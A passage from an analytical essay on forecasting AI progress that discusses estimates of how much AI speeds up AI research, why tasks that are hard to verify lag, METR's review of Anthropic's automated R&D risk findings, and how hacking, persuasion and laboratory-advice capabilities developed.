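With the same compute, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. Under that assumption, labour would have to rise 6.25-fold for progress to be 2.5 times as fast. If labour mattered more, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a 3.7-fold rise would be enough.

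If the tenfold figure is right, it counts against the idea that AI helps only with easily checked work. If AI did 80% of a researcher's job instantly and gave no help with the rest, the researcher would be only five times as fast. A tenfold gain requires AI to speed up at least 90% of the job. So either AI already helps with a good deal of hard-to-check research, or researchers have moved towards projects whose results are easy to check. The second seems quite possible, because Greenblatt believes that much current progress comes from fairly unexciting research, where fast engineers without great judgment can contribute a lot.

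AI is weakest at tasks that are hard to verify, as the law predicts. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Claude is weak at choosing goals, but Anthropic says it can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, which fits the same pattern. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

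### How well the predicted order held

Hacking improved very quickly in 2026, as forecast. But AI had already beaten elite debaters in text conversations around the end of 2025, months before any model completed even the Institute's small, weakly defended network. The two standards aren't equivalent, since one compares AI with top experts and the other measures whether it can complete a job. Even so, a forecaster who relied on ease of checking would have expected persuasion to come much later.

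Knowledge from text seems to have determined how quickly AI improved at persuasion and at giving advice on laboratory work. It probably also contributed a good deal to AI's hacking ability, because people have written so much about computer security. The best evidence that ease of checking matters comes from differences within a field. For example, the same AI, trained on the same text, is much better at running a well-specified experiment than at choosing a research goal.

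Forecasts would be more useful if they covered each step of a harmful project instead of a whole field. For each step, a forecaster could ask how much people have written about it, whether a computer can confirm success, and whether it needs physical work. If every step is necessary, the one AI is slowest to master limits the whole project, unless the people involved can already do it themselves. For example, AI that gives good advice but can't do laboratory work adds little for someone with no laboratory skills, but may be much more useful to a trained biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge.
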